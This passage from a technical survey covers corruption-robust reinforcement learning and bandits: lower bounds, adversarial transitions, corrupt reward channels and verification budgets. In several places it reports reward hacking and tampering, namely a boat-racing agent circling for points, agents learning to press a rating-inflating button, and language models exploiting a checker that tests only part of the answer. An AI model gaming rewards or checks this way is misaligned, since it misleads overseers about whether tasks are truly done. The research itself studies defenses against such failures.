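For a linear MDP with d features, the lower bound is of order dHε, where d is the number of state-action pairs in the tabular case. It holds even if the adversary changes only rewards and the learner chose how often to sample each pair. For online learning, the best lower bound that Zhang and colleagues cite is only of order Hε.

If the log covers all directions of the feature space about equally well, the algorithm's error is of order H³dε for large N, which matches the lower bound up to a factor of H². If the log covers only what some good policy does, the error scales as √ε, and the learner needs the value of ε to discount poorly supported estimates.

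Later papers vary what the adversary can corrupt. *On Corruption-Robustness in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies environments that respond to the policy in use. Its adversary can replace rewards and next states, but not the recorded state and action. This restriction alone does not remove the floor, because the argument above requires only false rewards on a rare pair. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) applies the fraction model to several agents whose rewards the learner estimates from human feedback.

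The timing of corruption also matters for logged data. In *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2023), the adversary acts during data collection, so a false next state changes the rest of the recorded episode. The paper measures corruption by ζ, the total change to the Bellman backup. For linear MDPs with n episodes, its corruption error is of order ζd/n. If ζ = εn, this becomes dε, which has the same dependence on d and ε as the lower bound.

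Zhang and colleagues also show why the learner needs to know ε when coverage is incomplete. For example, a log might contain 100,000 pulls of two arms, only 1,000 of them pulls of arm 1. In the log, arm 1 always paid 1 and arm 2 paid 1 half the time. Arm 1 is better if the log is clean, but if 1% of the log is corrupted, all 1,000 of arm 1's rewards could be forged and the arm may really pay nothing. A learner that does well on every large clean log has to choose arm 1, so it loses 0.5 per pull in the corrupted case. An online learner could pull both arms equally often, and corrupting 1% of all rounds could then affect only about 2% of arm 1's rewards.

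## Why corrupted transitions are harder than corrupted rewards

A learner can observe the same transition, in which a patient is prescribed a drug and stays ill, whether the corruption is in the data or in what actually happened. The hospital may have recorded a cured patient as still ill, in which case the data are wrong but the patient is well. Or the patient may have secretly stopped taking the drug and stayed ill, so the data accurately record a real harm.

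In the earlier two-step treatment example, drug A brings remission with probability 0.9 and drug B with probability 0.5. A learner gives drug A to 1,000 patients, and the adversary turns 400 remissions into illness.

| | False records | Real changes |
|---|---|---|
| Remissions in the data | 500 | 500 |
| Patients who recover | 900 | 500 |
| Expected recoveries under the same policy without corruption | 900 | 900 |

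When corruption only falsifies the records, the policy still earns what it would earn in the uncorrupted process, but when corruption changes the actual transitions, the reward the learner collects falls to 500.

Let V^π be the value of policy π in the uncorrupted process, and V_t^π its value in the process that ran in episode t. The two main definitions of regret are

$$R_{\text{true}} = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^{T} (V^{\pi} - V^{\pi_t}), \qquad R_{\text{obs}} = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^{T} (V_t^{\pi} - V_t^{\pi_t}).$$

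Chen et al. and Wei et al. use true regret, although the adversary in their models actually changes which states the learner visits. *No-Regret Online Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Losses and Transitions* (Jin, Rouyer et al., 2023) uses observed regret, as is usual for adversarial rewards.

A learner that always prescribes drug A has zero regret under both definitions, because neither counts the 400 patients whom no policy could have helped. If it instead always prescribes drug B, while the adversary is ready to lower drug A's success rate to 0.5, its true regret is 400 and its observed regret is 0. As in bandits, true regret is the better measure if the records are false, and observed regret is better if the changes are real. The exception is a trial meant to find a treatment for later, uncorrupted use, where true regret is better even if the changes are real.

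A false report can also cause real harm if it arrives during an episode. A robot whose camera shows the wrong position will choose its next action for that position. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) describes how imperceptible changes to the observed state can make a trained agent fail completely. The standard model for such attacks is the state-adversarial MDP, where a policy that is optimal under attack may not exist. The results below concern real changes to the transitions.

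### Why adversarial rewards are manageable

If the transitions are fixed, a policy π visits a given state at a given step, and takes a given action there, with the same probability in every episode. These probabilities form the policy's occupancy measure q^π. The policy's value in episode t is then

$$V_t^{\pi} = \sum_{s,a} q^{\pi}(s,a)\, r_t(s,a),$$

where s specifies both the state and the step. Only r_t changes between episodes, so the learner faces a linear problem with adversarial rewards. In the first section's example of ten states, two actions and five steps, there are about 10¹⁵ policies but only 100 combinations of state, step and action. Whenever the learner tries one combination, it gains information about every policy that uses it.

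Jin and colleagues cite a 2020 algorithm, UOB-REPS, that exploits this. It is not given the transitions in advance and gets reward feedback only along its own path, but its observed regret is still of order HS√(AT), ignoring logarithms, no matter how the adversary sets the rewards. S counts the states at all steps, which is 50 in the example. Over a million episodes, HS√(AT) is about 350,000, while the largest possible regret is 5 million.

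When an adversary controls the transitions, a policy no longer has a single occupancy measure. The same policy may reach a state in nearly every episode this week and never next week. *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses* points out that this removes the object optimized by algorithms that work with occupancy measures. Policy-optimization methods, which adjust the policy directly, have the same problem because their proofs assume that the benchmark policy's occupancy measure stays fixed.

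### A lock with eight combinations

*Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2020) proves that the difficulty lies in the problem itself, not just in the known methods. The proof uses a "combination lock", and the 2026 paper on partially adversarial transitions gives a simpler version of this lock.

Suppose an episode has three steps. At each step, the learner is in a red or a blue room, one of which is on the track and the other off it, and goes left or right. The correct actions, which the learner doesn't know, are left, right, left. The learner starts on the track. A correct action takes it to the next room on the track, and a wrong action takes it off the track for the rest of the episode. At the end, it receives a reward of 1 with probability slightly above one half if it is still on the track, and exactly one half otherwise.

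Before each episode, the adversary tosses a coin for every step to decide which color is on the track, but the code never changes. The learner sees the colors, but each room is red half the time whether or not the learner has made a mistake. The learner therefore gets information about the code only from the final reward, which depends on the whole code. This makes finding the best of the eight codes as hard as finding the best arm of an eight-armed bandit.

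If the colors stayed fixed, the learner could work out where each action leads from each room, one step at a time, with only 12 combinations of room, step and action to try. An adversary restricted to rewards cannot build such a lock, because the reward for an action in a room cannot depend on how the learner got there.

With H steps there are 2^H codes, and the lower bound on regret is of order

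$$\min\{\sqrt{2^H T},\; T\}.$$

Over a million episodes, without constants, this gives:

| Steps H | Combinations of room, step and action | Codes | Lower bound on regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12 | 8 | 2,800 |
| 10 | 40 | 1,024 | 32,000 |
| 20 | 80 | 1,048,576 | 1,000,000 |

With 20 steps per episode, regret is linear for the whole game. With 40 steps, the learner would need about 10¹² episodes to do better than linear regret. The bound still eventually grows like √T, so freely chosen transitions rule out regret of order √T only when its dependence on H is reasonable. The adversary is oblivious, and the bound holds even for a learner that remembers everything it saw earlier in the episode.

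Tian and colleagues study this problem in games where an opponent's hidden moves affect the transitions, so the learner cannot learn the transition function even from unlimited data. They propose an easier benchmark, the reward that the learner could guarantee against the worst possible opponent, and achieve regret of order T^{2/3} against it. In the lock, an opponent that can reroute the learner at will can hold it to an average reward of one half. Any sequence of actions earns that much, so the learner can meet the benchmark without finding the code.

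### What the learner sees

The lock works only if the learner sees nothing but its own path. If the learner saw the full transition function after each episode, one episode would reveal the code, because only the correct action keeps the learner on the track. *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses* derives how regret depends on feedback when both transitions and rewards are fully adversarial. Regret is measured against the best Markov policy, which chooses actions using only the current state and step, and S now denotes the number of states at a single step.

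| Transitions the learner sees | Rewards the learner sees | Order of the regret |
|---|---|---|
| All | All | √(H³ST log A) |
| All | Its own path | Between √(H³SAT) and √(H³S²AT log A) |
| Its own path | All | At least √(A^{H−1}ST) |
| Its own path | Its own path | √(A^H ST) |

The exponential factor appears only when the transitions are hidden. Hiding the rewards costs comparatively little.

With full information, the learner can achieve the bound in the first row by running Hedge with every policy as an expert, which in the running example means updating 10¹⁵ weights. *Online Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Adversarially Chosen Transition Probability Distributions* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Bartlett and colleagues, 2013) showed that there is probably no efficient alternative. The learner in the proof sees the complete map before each journey and every cost afterwards, so the only obstacle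 is computing time.

The proof turns a standard hard problem, learning parity with noise, into a route-finding problem. In the parity problem, the learner receives strings of n bits, one at a time, and has to predict whether the number of ones in a fixed, secret set of positions is odd. Some of the answers it later receives are wrong. The best known algorithm takes time exponential in about n/log n, and cryptographers have based encryption schemes on the problem's difficulty.

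For each string, the adversary draws a road with two lanes, a and b. The traveler starts in lane a. At position i, it may change lanes if the i-th bit is 1 and must stay in its lane if the bit is 0. Finishing in lane a counts as predicting "even", finishing in lane b counts as predicting "odd", and a wrong prediction incurs a loss of 1.

Suppose the secret positions are 1 and 2, and the string is 101. A traveler who changes lanes at every secret position where the road allows it will change at position 1, have no choice at position 2 and stay in the same lane at position 3. The traveler correctly finishes in lane b, because exactly one of the first two bits is 1. This fixed policy predicts the parity of the secret bits in every string, so its total loss is the number of false answers. A learner with low regret would do almost as well. If it also ran in polynomial time, it would be an efficient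 algorithm for learning parity with noise.

The problem is hard only when the adversary controls both the map and the costs. If the map changes arbitrarily but each road's average cost is fixed, the learner can estimate the cost of each road, and an efficient linear bandit algorithm achieves regret of order √T. Efficient algorithms also exist for arbitrary costs when the maps come from a fixed distribution. When both costs and maps are arbitrary, Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues give an efficient algorithm with regret that grows in proportion to the number of distinct maps, so an adversary that alternates among a few maps does little harm.

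### Paying only for changes in the transitions

Limiting how much the transitions change makes the problem learnable again, even if the learner isn't told what they are. Jin and colleagues let an oblivious adversary choose arbitrary rewards and arbitrary transition functions P_t. They measure the changes in the transitions by C^P, the same total that Chen and colleagues use, but count changes from whichever fixed transition function P′ makes the total smallest rather than from a "true" one. In the lock, this P′ sends the learner to red or blue with equal probability. Each actual transition differs from it by 1, so C^P grows by about H per episode, or 3 million over a million episodes of three steps each.

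Ignoring factors of H, S and A, Jin and colleagues prove the bound of order √T + C^P on observed regret from the previous section, which does not grow with corruption of the rewards. The older bound by Wei and colleagues adds a term C^L for that corruption. Suppose that over a million episodes C^L is 500,000 and C^P is 1,000. On observed regret, the bound by Jin and colleagues is 2,000 and the one by Wei and colleagues is 502,000. On true regret, both are of order 502,000, because converting between the two definitions of regret can add a term of order C^P + C^L. The result on observed regret therefore implies the one on true regret, but not the other way round.

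Some linear dependence of regret on C^P is unavoidable. An adversary can use the lock for about C^P/H episodes and then make all actions equally good. If there are more codes than episodes, the learner is unlikely to find the code in time, so its regret is of order C^P/H.

The proven constants are far worse than this. The full corruption term is C^P·HS⁴A times a logarithm. With 50 states, two actions and five steps, each unit of C^P adds more than 60 million to the bound, although a unit of transition corruption can change a policy's value by at most about 5.

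### Why one transition model is not enough

UOB-REPS handles arbitrary rewards by estimating a single transition function. Wider confidence intervals help it estimate P′, the fixed function closest to all the P_t, but they don't make it robust to corrupted transitions. The path in episode t comes from P_t, which can be far from every transition function in the intervals.

Corrupted transitions first cause problems in the algorithm's estimates of losses (1 minus the reward). As in EXP3, the algorithm divides an observed loss by the probability of observing it. It doesn't know this probability, so it uses u, the highest probability of visiting that state and action under any transition function in its confidence set. With fixed transitions, the actual probability is almost certainly no higher than u, so the estimated loss is on average no higher than the actual loss.

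Suppose u is 0.01 for some state, and in 50 episodes the adversary forces the learner into that state and sets the loss to 1. Each visit adds 100 to the estimate, so the estimated losses total 5,000 while the actual losses total 50. This uses only about 100 units of C^P. A good policy that normally goes through that state now looks 5,000 worse than it should.

In a bandit, only an adversary that acts after seeing the learner's choice has this kind of influence. An adversary that controls transitions has it without seeing the learner's action, because it can raise the probability of a visit from 0.01 to 1 while the learner still divides by 0.01.

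Jin and colleagues compensate by subtracting a bonus from the estimated losses. The ideal bonus would be the episode's corruption divided by u, but the learner is assumed, for now, to know only the total corruption C^P, not the corruption in each episode. It groups episodes by the size of u, with each group covering a factor of two. For the first C^P/(2H) episodes in each group, it uses a bonus of 4H/u, twice the largest that could be necessary, and after that it uses none. With five steps and C^P = 1,000, the bonus is 20/u in the first 100 episodes of each group. Some of these bonuses go to uncorrupted episodes, but their sum is large enough for any corruption within the total C^P. Since the learner plans to visit the state with probability at most u, each bonus adds at most 4H to the regret. In total, the bonuses add regret of order C^P log T for each state.

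The inflated estimates also make the learner change its policy too sharply. The original algorithm limits its updates with an entropy penalty, and its proof holds only if the actual probability of a visit divided by u stays below about 1. In the example this ratio is 100. Jin and colleagues replace the entropy penalty with a log-barrier, which penalizes an update much more heavily when it pushes a small probability towards zero. The division by u then cancels in the proof.

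### When the learner does not know C^P

As with COBE, the learner can run copies of the algorithm with different guesses of C^P. COBE's guarantee requires stochastic rewards, so Jin and colleagues use a bandit-style master algorithm to choose among the copies. The master's probability of choosing each copy changes between episodes, and the corruption term of a rarely chosen copy could be multiplied by the inverse of that copy's lowest probability.

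To prevent this, each copy consists of about log₂ T instances, one for each range of probabilities. For example, one instance handles the episodes where the master's probability is between 1/16 and 1/8. It randomly discards some of the feedback so that the chance of receiving any is exactly 1/16. If C^P is 1,000, about 62 units of corruption reach this instance, which is set to tolerate 250 plus a logarithmic margin. The final regret is again of order √T + C^P, up to logarithms.

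If the rewards are stochastic apart from corruption C^L, the √T term improves to U + √(U·C^L), as in the bounds for fixed transitions in the previous section. Jin and colleagues need to know C^P to get this bound, because the reduction itself adds √T to the regret. They leave open whether a learner can achieve it without knowing C^P.

### A few steps that are always vulnerable

A budget on C^P poorly describes a communication network with one compromised router. If the adversary controls the transitions at a single step in every episode, C^P grows in proportion to T and the bound above is vacuous. *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses* instead lets the adversary choose transitions freely at Λ fixed steps, while transitions at the other steps stay the same across episodes. Rewards may be arbitrary at every step.

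The algorithms recover a fixed object to optimize by splitting the probability of reaching a state into two factors. One is the probability of reaching it given what happened at the vulnerable steps, which depends only on the policy and the fixed transitions. The other is the probability that the adversary's transitions produce those events, which changes between episodes and which the learner treats as part of the loss. If the vulnerable steps are consecutive, regret against the best Markov policy is of order

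$$H\sqrt{T S^3 A^{\Lambda+1}},$$

plus terms that do not depend on Λ. The regret is thus exponential in the number of vulnerable steps instead of the whole horizon. With 20 steps, two states, two actions and a million episodes, the full expression is about 1.3 million for one vulnerable step, out of a possible 20 million. If all 19 transitions are vulnerable, it is far above 20 million. A learner that doesn't know which steps are vulnerable can run a copy of the algorithm for every possible set of Λ steps, which adds a term of order T^{2/3}. The paper's authors doubt that this rate is the best possible.

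Markov policies are also no longer the strongest benchmark. Suppose a road is icy on some days, and a car takes two corners that look the same whether or not they are icy. A driver who slipped at the first corner should slow down for the second, but a Markov policy cannot make this adjustment because it ignores what happened at the first. With fixed transitions, the past adds nothing to the current state, but here it helps to identify the day's transition function. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Minimax Optimal Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, prove that with fully adversarial transitions the optimal policy must depend on history. They achieve regret of order √((SA)^H T) against the best history-dependent policy, with a matching lower bound. For two states, two actions and three steps, the factor in front of √T is 8, compared with 4 when the benchmark is the best Markov policy. At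 20 steps, the factors are about a million and 1,400.

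## Corruption without a budget

A fault can also be permanent. Suppose the ad platform's tracking software loses half the clicks on the better ad in this way, so the observed click probabilities are 0.3 and 0.4 instead of 0.6 and 0.4. Over a million rounds, C_max is about 300,000. Always showing the worse ad would make the platform miss out on only about 200,000 clicks, so a regret bound with a term of order C gives no useful guarantee.

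In the budget model of Lykouris and colleagues, the learner can reduce the effect of corruption by collecting more data, because C units of corruption move an average of n rewards by at most C/n. The faulty tracker's total corruption has no limit. After n showings of the better ad, it has lost about 0.3n clicks, so the average is too low by about 0.3 however large n is, and more data only make the platform more confident in the wrong estimate.

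### The corrupt reward MDP

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, model such faults by adding a corruption function to an ordinary MDP. Each state s has a true reward Ṙ(s) between 0 and 1, and the learner observes

$$\hat R(s) = C_s(\dot R(s)),$$

where C_s is a fixed function for that state, not a budget. For an accurate sensor, C_s(x) = x. For a sensor stuck at its maximum, C_s(x) = 1. The learner knows which combinations of rewards, transitions and corruption functions are possible, but not which one is real. Regret counts true rewards and takes the worst case over all the possibilities.

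Corruption in this model does not require a malicious adversary. In one of the paper's examples, a learner trained on a boat-racing game learned to score highly by circling in a lagoon and repeatedly hitting the same targets, while losing every race. If the designers wanted it to win, its true reward for circling was zero.

Everitt and colleagues prove a "no free lunch" theorem for this model. If every reward function and every corruption function is possible, any learner's worst-case regret is at least half the largest regret that any policy could have. The proof pairs each world with a mirror image, in which each true reward x becomes 1 − x and the corruption functions change so that the observations stay the same. Here is such a pair for a household robot that can stand in the shower or work in the kitchen:

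| | True reward (shower, kitchen) | Observed reward (shower, kitchen) | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| World A | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | Stay in the shower |
| World B | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | Stay in the kitchen |

The robot behaves the same way in both worlds because it sees the same things. If it spends 700 of 1,000 steps in the shower, its regret is 300 in world A and 700 in world B.

In general, let M and m be the highest and lowest total true rewards that any policy can earn in the original world. A policy that earns G there has regret M − G. In the mirror world it earns T − G and the best policy earns T − m, so the first policy's regret is G − m. The two regrets add up to M − m, so at least one of them is at least (M − m)/2. This argument holds for any number of steps.

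*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves similar limits for language models trained with automated checks, such as running a program against a set of tests. A fixed checker makes the same mistake about the same response every time, so the complete training record has the same distribution whether all accepted responses are correct or some are wrong. Even if the developers know that some are wrong, no method that uses only this record, or adds more results from the same checker, is guaranteed to make wrong responses rarer without also making correct ones rarer.

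### Limiting the number of corrupt states

Instead of a budget, a threat model can allow at most q corrupt states, with no limit on how large the corruption in them is or how long it lasts. Everitt and colleagues also consider limiting the size of each error, as the theory of misspecification does. They point out that their own examples violate this limit, because a corrupt state can have a high observed reward and a true reward near zero.

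A limit on q does not protect a learner that settles on one state. Suppose ten states display rewards of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, the learner can stay in any of them, and two may be corrupt. If the learner picks the state displaying 1, that state's true reward may be 0.1, while the state displaying 0.1 has a true reward of 1. The learner then loses 0.9 on every step. Everitt and colleagues show that a Bayesian learner that tries to maximize true reward, and uses observed rewards only as evidence, can do equally badly. Under almost any prior, there is some world in which it also comes to prefer a single state, and another world with the same observations in which that state is the worst.

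Randomization limits the damage. A "quantilizing" agent first visits every state, then picks one at random from all those with an observed reward above a threshold, and stays there. For S states and a suitable threshold, its average regret per step is at most

$$1 - \left(1 - \sqrt{q/S}\right)^2 .$$

If up to ten of 1,000 states may be corrupt, the threshold is 0.9. The theorem assumes that at least 100 states have a true reward of 0.9 or more. The agent then picks a corrupt state with probability below 10%, so its average true reward is at least 0.81. It may lose up to 0.19 per step forever, but a learner that settles on one preferred state may lose 0.999 per step.

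The bound also requires that the agent can reach every state and stay there. A more general version drops the requirement that the agent can stay, but its guarantee can be much weaker. Ordinary random exploration is not a substitute, because it randomizes over actions, and most actions may lead to the same corrupt state.

Everitt and colleagues tested the quantilizing agent on a grid of 25 tiles, one of which displayed a reward of 1 but was worth 0. Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action, spent nearly all its time on that tile and earned a true reward of about 0.01 per step. With four good tiles worth 0.9 each, the quantilizing agent earned 0.67 to 0.77, close to the 0.72 expected from choosing evenly among the five attractive tiles. With only one good tile, it should have earned about 0.45, but the reported averages ranged from 0.05 to 0.38, depending on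 the threshold. All the thresholds admit the same two tiles, so the agent's definition does not explain the difference.

The method also gives up reward when nothing is corrupt. In the boat race this loss might be modest, since circling scored only about 20% more than winning. But *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that limiting optimization in general is unlikely to be worth the lost performance, because it restricts all of an agent's planning.

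Assumptions about the pattern of corruption can help too. *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes* (Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues, 2019) shows that a learner can detect corrupt states and find the best policy if the corruption is sufficiently "spiky".

### Feedback about one state from others

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the learner sees a state's reward only while it is in that state, so if the sensor is broken there, the learner has no other report to check it against. Everitt and colleagues call feedback "decoupled" if the learner can also receive reports about other states. For example, the household robot could ask someone in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is useful.

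Suppose there are two states, the learner observes rewards for both states from each one, and at most one state is corrupt, meaning that observations made there can be false. If the learner observes (0, 1) from both states, these must be the true rewards, because otherwise both states would be corrupt. A learner that observes only its current state's reward would see the same 0 and 1, but the true rewards could be (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1).

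If at most q states give false reports, the learner can find a state's true reward by majority vote among more than 2q reporting states. One report from a state known to be safe is also enough. If every state meets one of these conditions and the learner can travel between all states, it learns all the true rewards in finite expected time, and its regret then grows more slowly than T.

This guarantee requires that errors depend on where the learner receives a report, not on which state the report describes. A supervisor who wrongly believes that standing in the shower is useful will give the same wrong report wherever the learner is, so a majority vote cannot correct it.

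*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar et al., 2020) applies the idea to actions. At each step, the learner takes one action and asks a supervisor to rate another, drawing both independently from its current policy. It learns only from the rating. Suppose the supervisor rates working at 1 and pressing a button at 0, but pressing the button adds 10 to whatever rating the learner receives in that step. A standard learner sees 1 for working and 10 for pressing the button. If a decoupled learner does each half the time, the ratings it receives average 6 for working and 5 for pressing the button, so the difference is still 1, as in the supervisor's own ratings.

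Uesato and colleagues prove that the average policy-gradient update is then the same as with uncorrupted ratings, however long the tampering continues. The proof requires the tampering to add the same amount to the rating of whichever action the learner asks about. If pressing the button raised only the ratings for pressing it, the method would fail. The supervisor must also judge the long-term consequences of each action correctly. In the paper's simulated 3D environment, where these assumptions held, standard algorithms learned to tamper and the decoupled ones did not.

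### A known corruption channel

If the platform knows that its tracker loses half the clicks on the better ad, it can correct for the loss by doubling that ad's observed average. *Corrupt Bandits for Preserving Local Privacy* (Gajane, Urvoy and Kaufmann, 2017) studies bandits where a known function g_a maps each arm a's mean true reward to its mean observed reward. The functions can differ between arms, so the arm with the highest observed mean may not be the best.

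Their main application is deliberate corruption for privacy. Suppose each visitor's device reports truthfully whether the visitor clicked with probability p = 0.75, and reports the opposite otherwise. The platform then sees click probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 instead of 0.6 and 0.4. About 250,000 of a million reports are false, yet regret is still logarithmic, with a bound of order

$$\sum_{a \ne a^*} \frac{\log T}{\Delta(a)\,(2p-1)^2},$$

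which is four times the bound for truthful reports. If the platform knew only that a quarter of its data came from an arbitrary source, it could not tell these ads apart, because such contamination can hide gaps of up to 0.33.

The algorithms need each g_a to be continuous and either strictly increasing or strictly decreasing. A sensor stuck at its maximum gives the same output for every true reward, so knowing about the fault does not help. Gajane and colleagues also prove a lower bound that their algorithms match as T grows.

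*Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (Wang, Liu and Li, 2018) extends the idea to MDPs by correcting each reward individually. In the privacy example, the learner would replace every observed 1 with 1.5 and every observed 0 with −0.5. The corrected reward then averages 0.75 × 1.5 − 0.25 × 0.5 = 1 when the true reward is 1, and 0 when the true reward is 0. Q-learning with the corrected rewards converges to the best policy, although the corrections make the rewards noisier. The bound on the number of samples is again four times as large in this example, and it grows without limit as p approaches one half.

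This is consistent with the no-free-lunch theorem, which assumes the learner does not know the corruption function. When the error rates are unknown but true rewards are deterministic, Wang, Liu and Li estimate the rates from repeated observations of the same state and action. Their method suits random errors, but a sensor that gives the same wrong reading every time would look perfectly accurate.

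### A limited number of verified rewards

A learner may be able to pay for some uncorrupted observations, for instance by auditing reports or using a secure connection. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (2016) analyzes how much a small verified dataset can help a learner that also has a large untrusted one. *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification* (Rangi, Xu and colleagues, 2021) studies this question for bandits, with an adversary that sees each action and its reward and can alter every reward the learner does not verify.

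The simplest defense is to verify every reward until one arm is clearly the best, then pull that arm in every remaining round and ignore all further observations. For the two ads, arm elimination typically needs about 2,800 showings of each, so the platform would verify roughly 5,600 rewards in a million rounds. This defense takes on the order of log T/Δ² verifications for each worse arm and gives regret of order log T/Δ, however much the adversary corrupts. Rangi and colleagues prove that regret of order log T is impossible if the number of verifications grows more slowly than log T.

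A fixed number of verifications ν gives a weaker guarantee when gaps can be arbitrarily small. Dividing ν clean rewards among K arms leaves gaps of about √(K/ν) hard to detect, and an adversary with no budget limit can make all other data useless. The worst-case regret is therefore at least of order

$$T\sqrt{K/\nu}.$$

For two arms, a million rounds and 10,000 verifications, this is about 14,000. If the adversary does have a budget C and must act before the learner chooses, a modified version of BARBAR has regret of order min{C, T/√ν}, ignoring logarithms, the uncorrupted regret and the dependence on K. In this example, verification improves the bound only if C exceeds about 10,000.

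Shi (2026), in *Communication-Corruption Coupling and Verification in Cooperative Multi-Objective Bandits*, considers a team of N agents that share a verification budget. Agents recommend arms to one another and can attach a confidence interval calculated only from verified rewards. Once these intervals extend no more than a quarter of the smallest gap either way, the best arm's interval lies entirely above all the others, and every agent switches to that arm. For a single objective, this takes a number of verifications of order

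$$\frac{K}{\Delta_{\min}^2}\log(KNT).$$

The regret then no longer depends on the amount of corruption, even if corruption grows in proportion to the total number of pulls. Without any clean data, such corruption makes regret linear.

The constants matter in short games. With 20 arms, ten agents, a smallest gap of 0.2 and a failure probability of 1%, the proof requires about 79,000 verified rewards. In a game of 10,000 rounds, that is most of the 100,000 pulls, but in a game of a million rounds it is only about 1%.

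Some rewards may be impossible to verify. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) studies learners that cannot always see their rewards. If even one reward is never visible, the learner may be unable to find the best policy. In that case, the paper assumes that every such reward has its lowest possible value and finds the best policy under that assumption.

Moya and colleagues train language models using audits that reveal whether an accepted response is correct. Their method makes audited errors less likely without changing how fast the acceptance rate grows, so probability moves from wrong answers to correct ones. The proof assumes that the checker never rejects a correct response, that the audits cover every accepted error the model might produce, and that the correction is stronger than the reward's push towards errors.

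In an experiment, a small language model had to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules, but the checker tested only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning. After standard training, the checker accepted 99.4% of responses to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. Auditing every accepted response during training raised correctness to 97.2%, and auditing a random quarter raised it to 95.2%. Auditing a quarter does not meet the proof's coverage condition. It probably worked because many errors came from copying the hint, so the audited errors resembled the rest.
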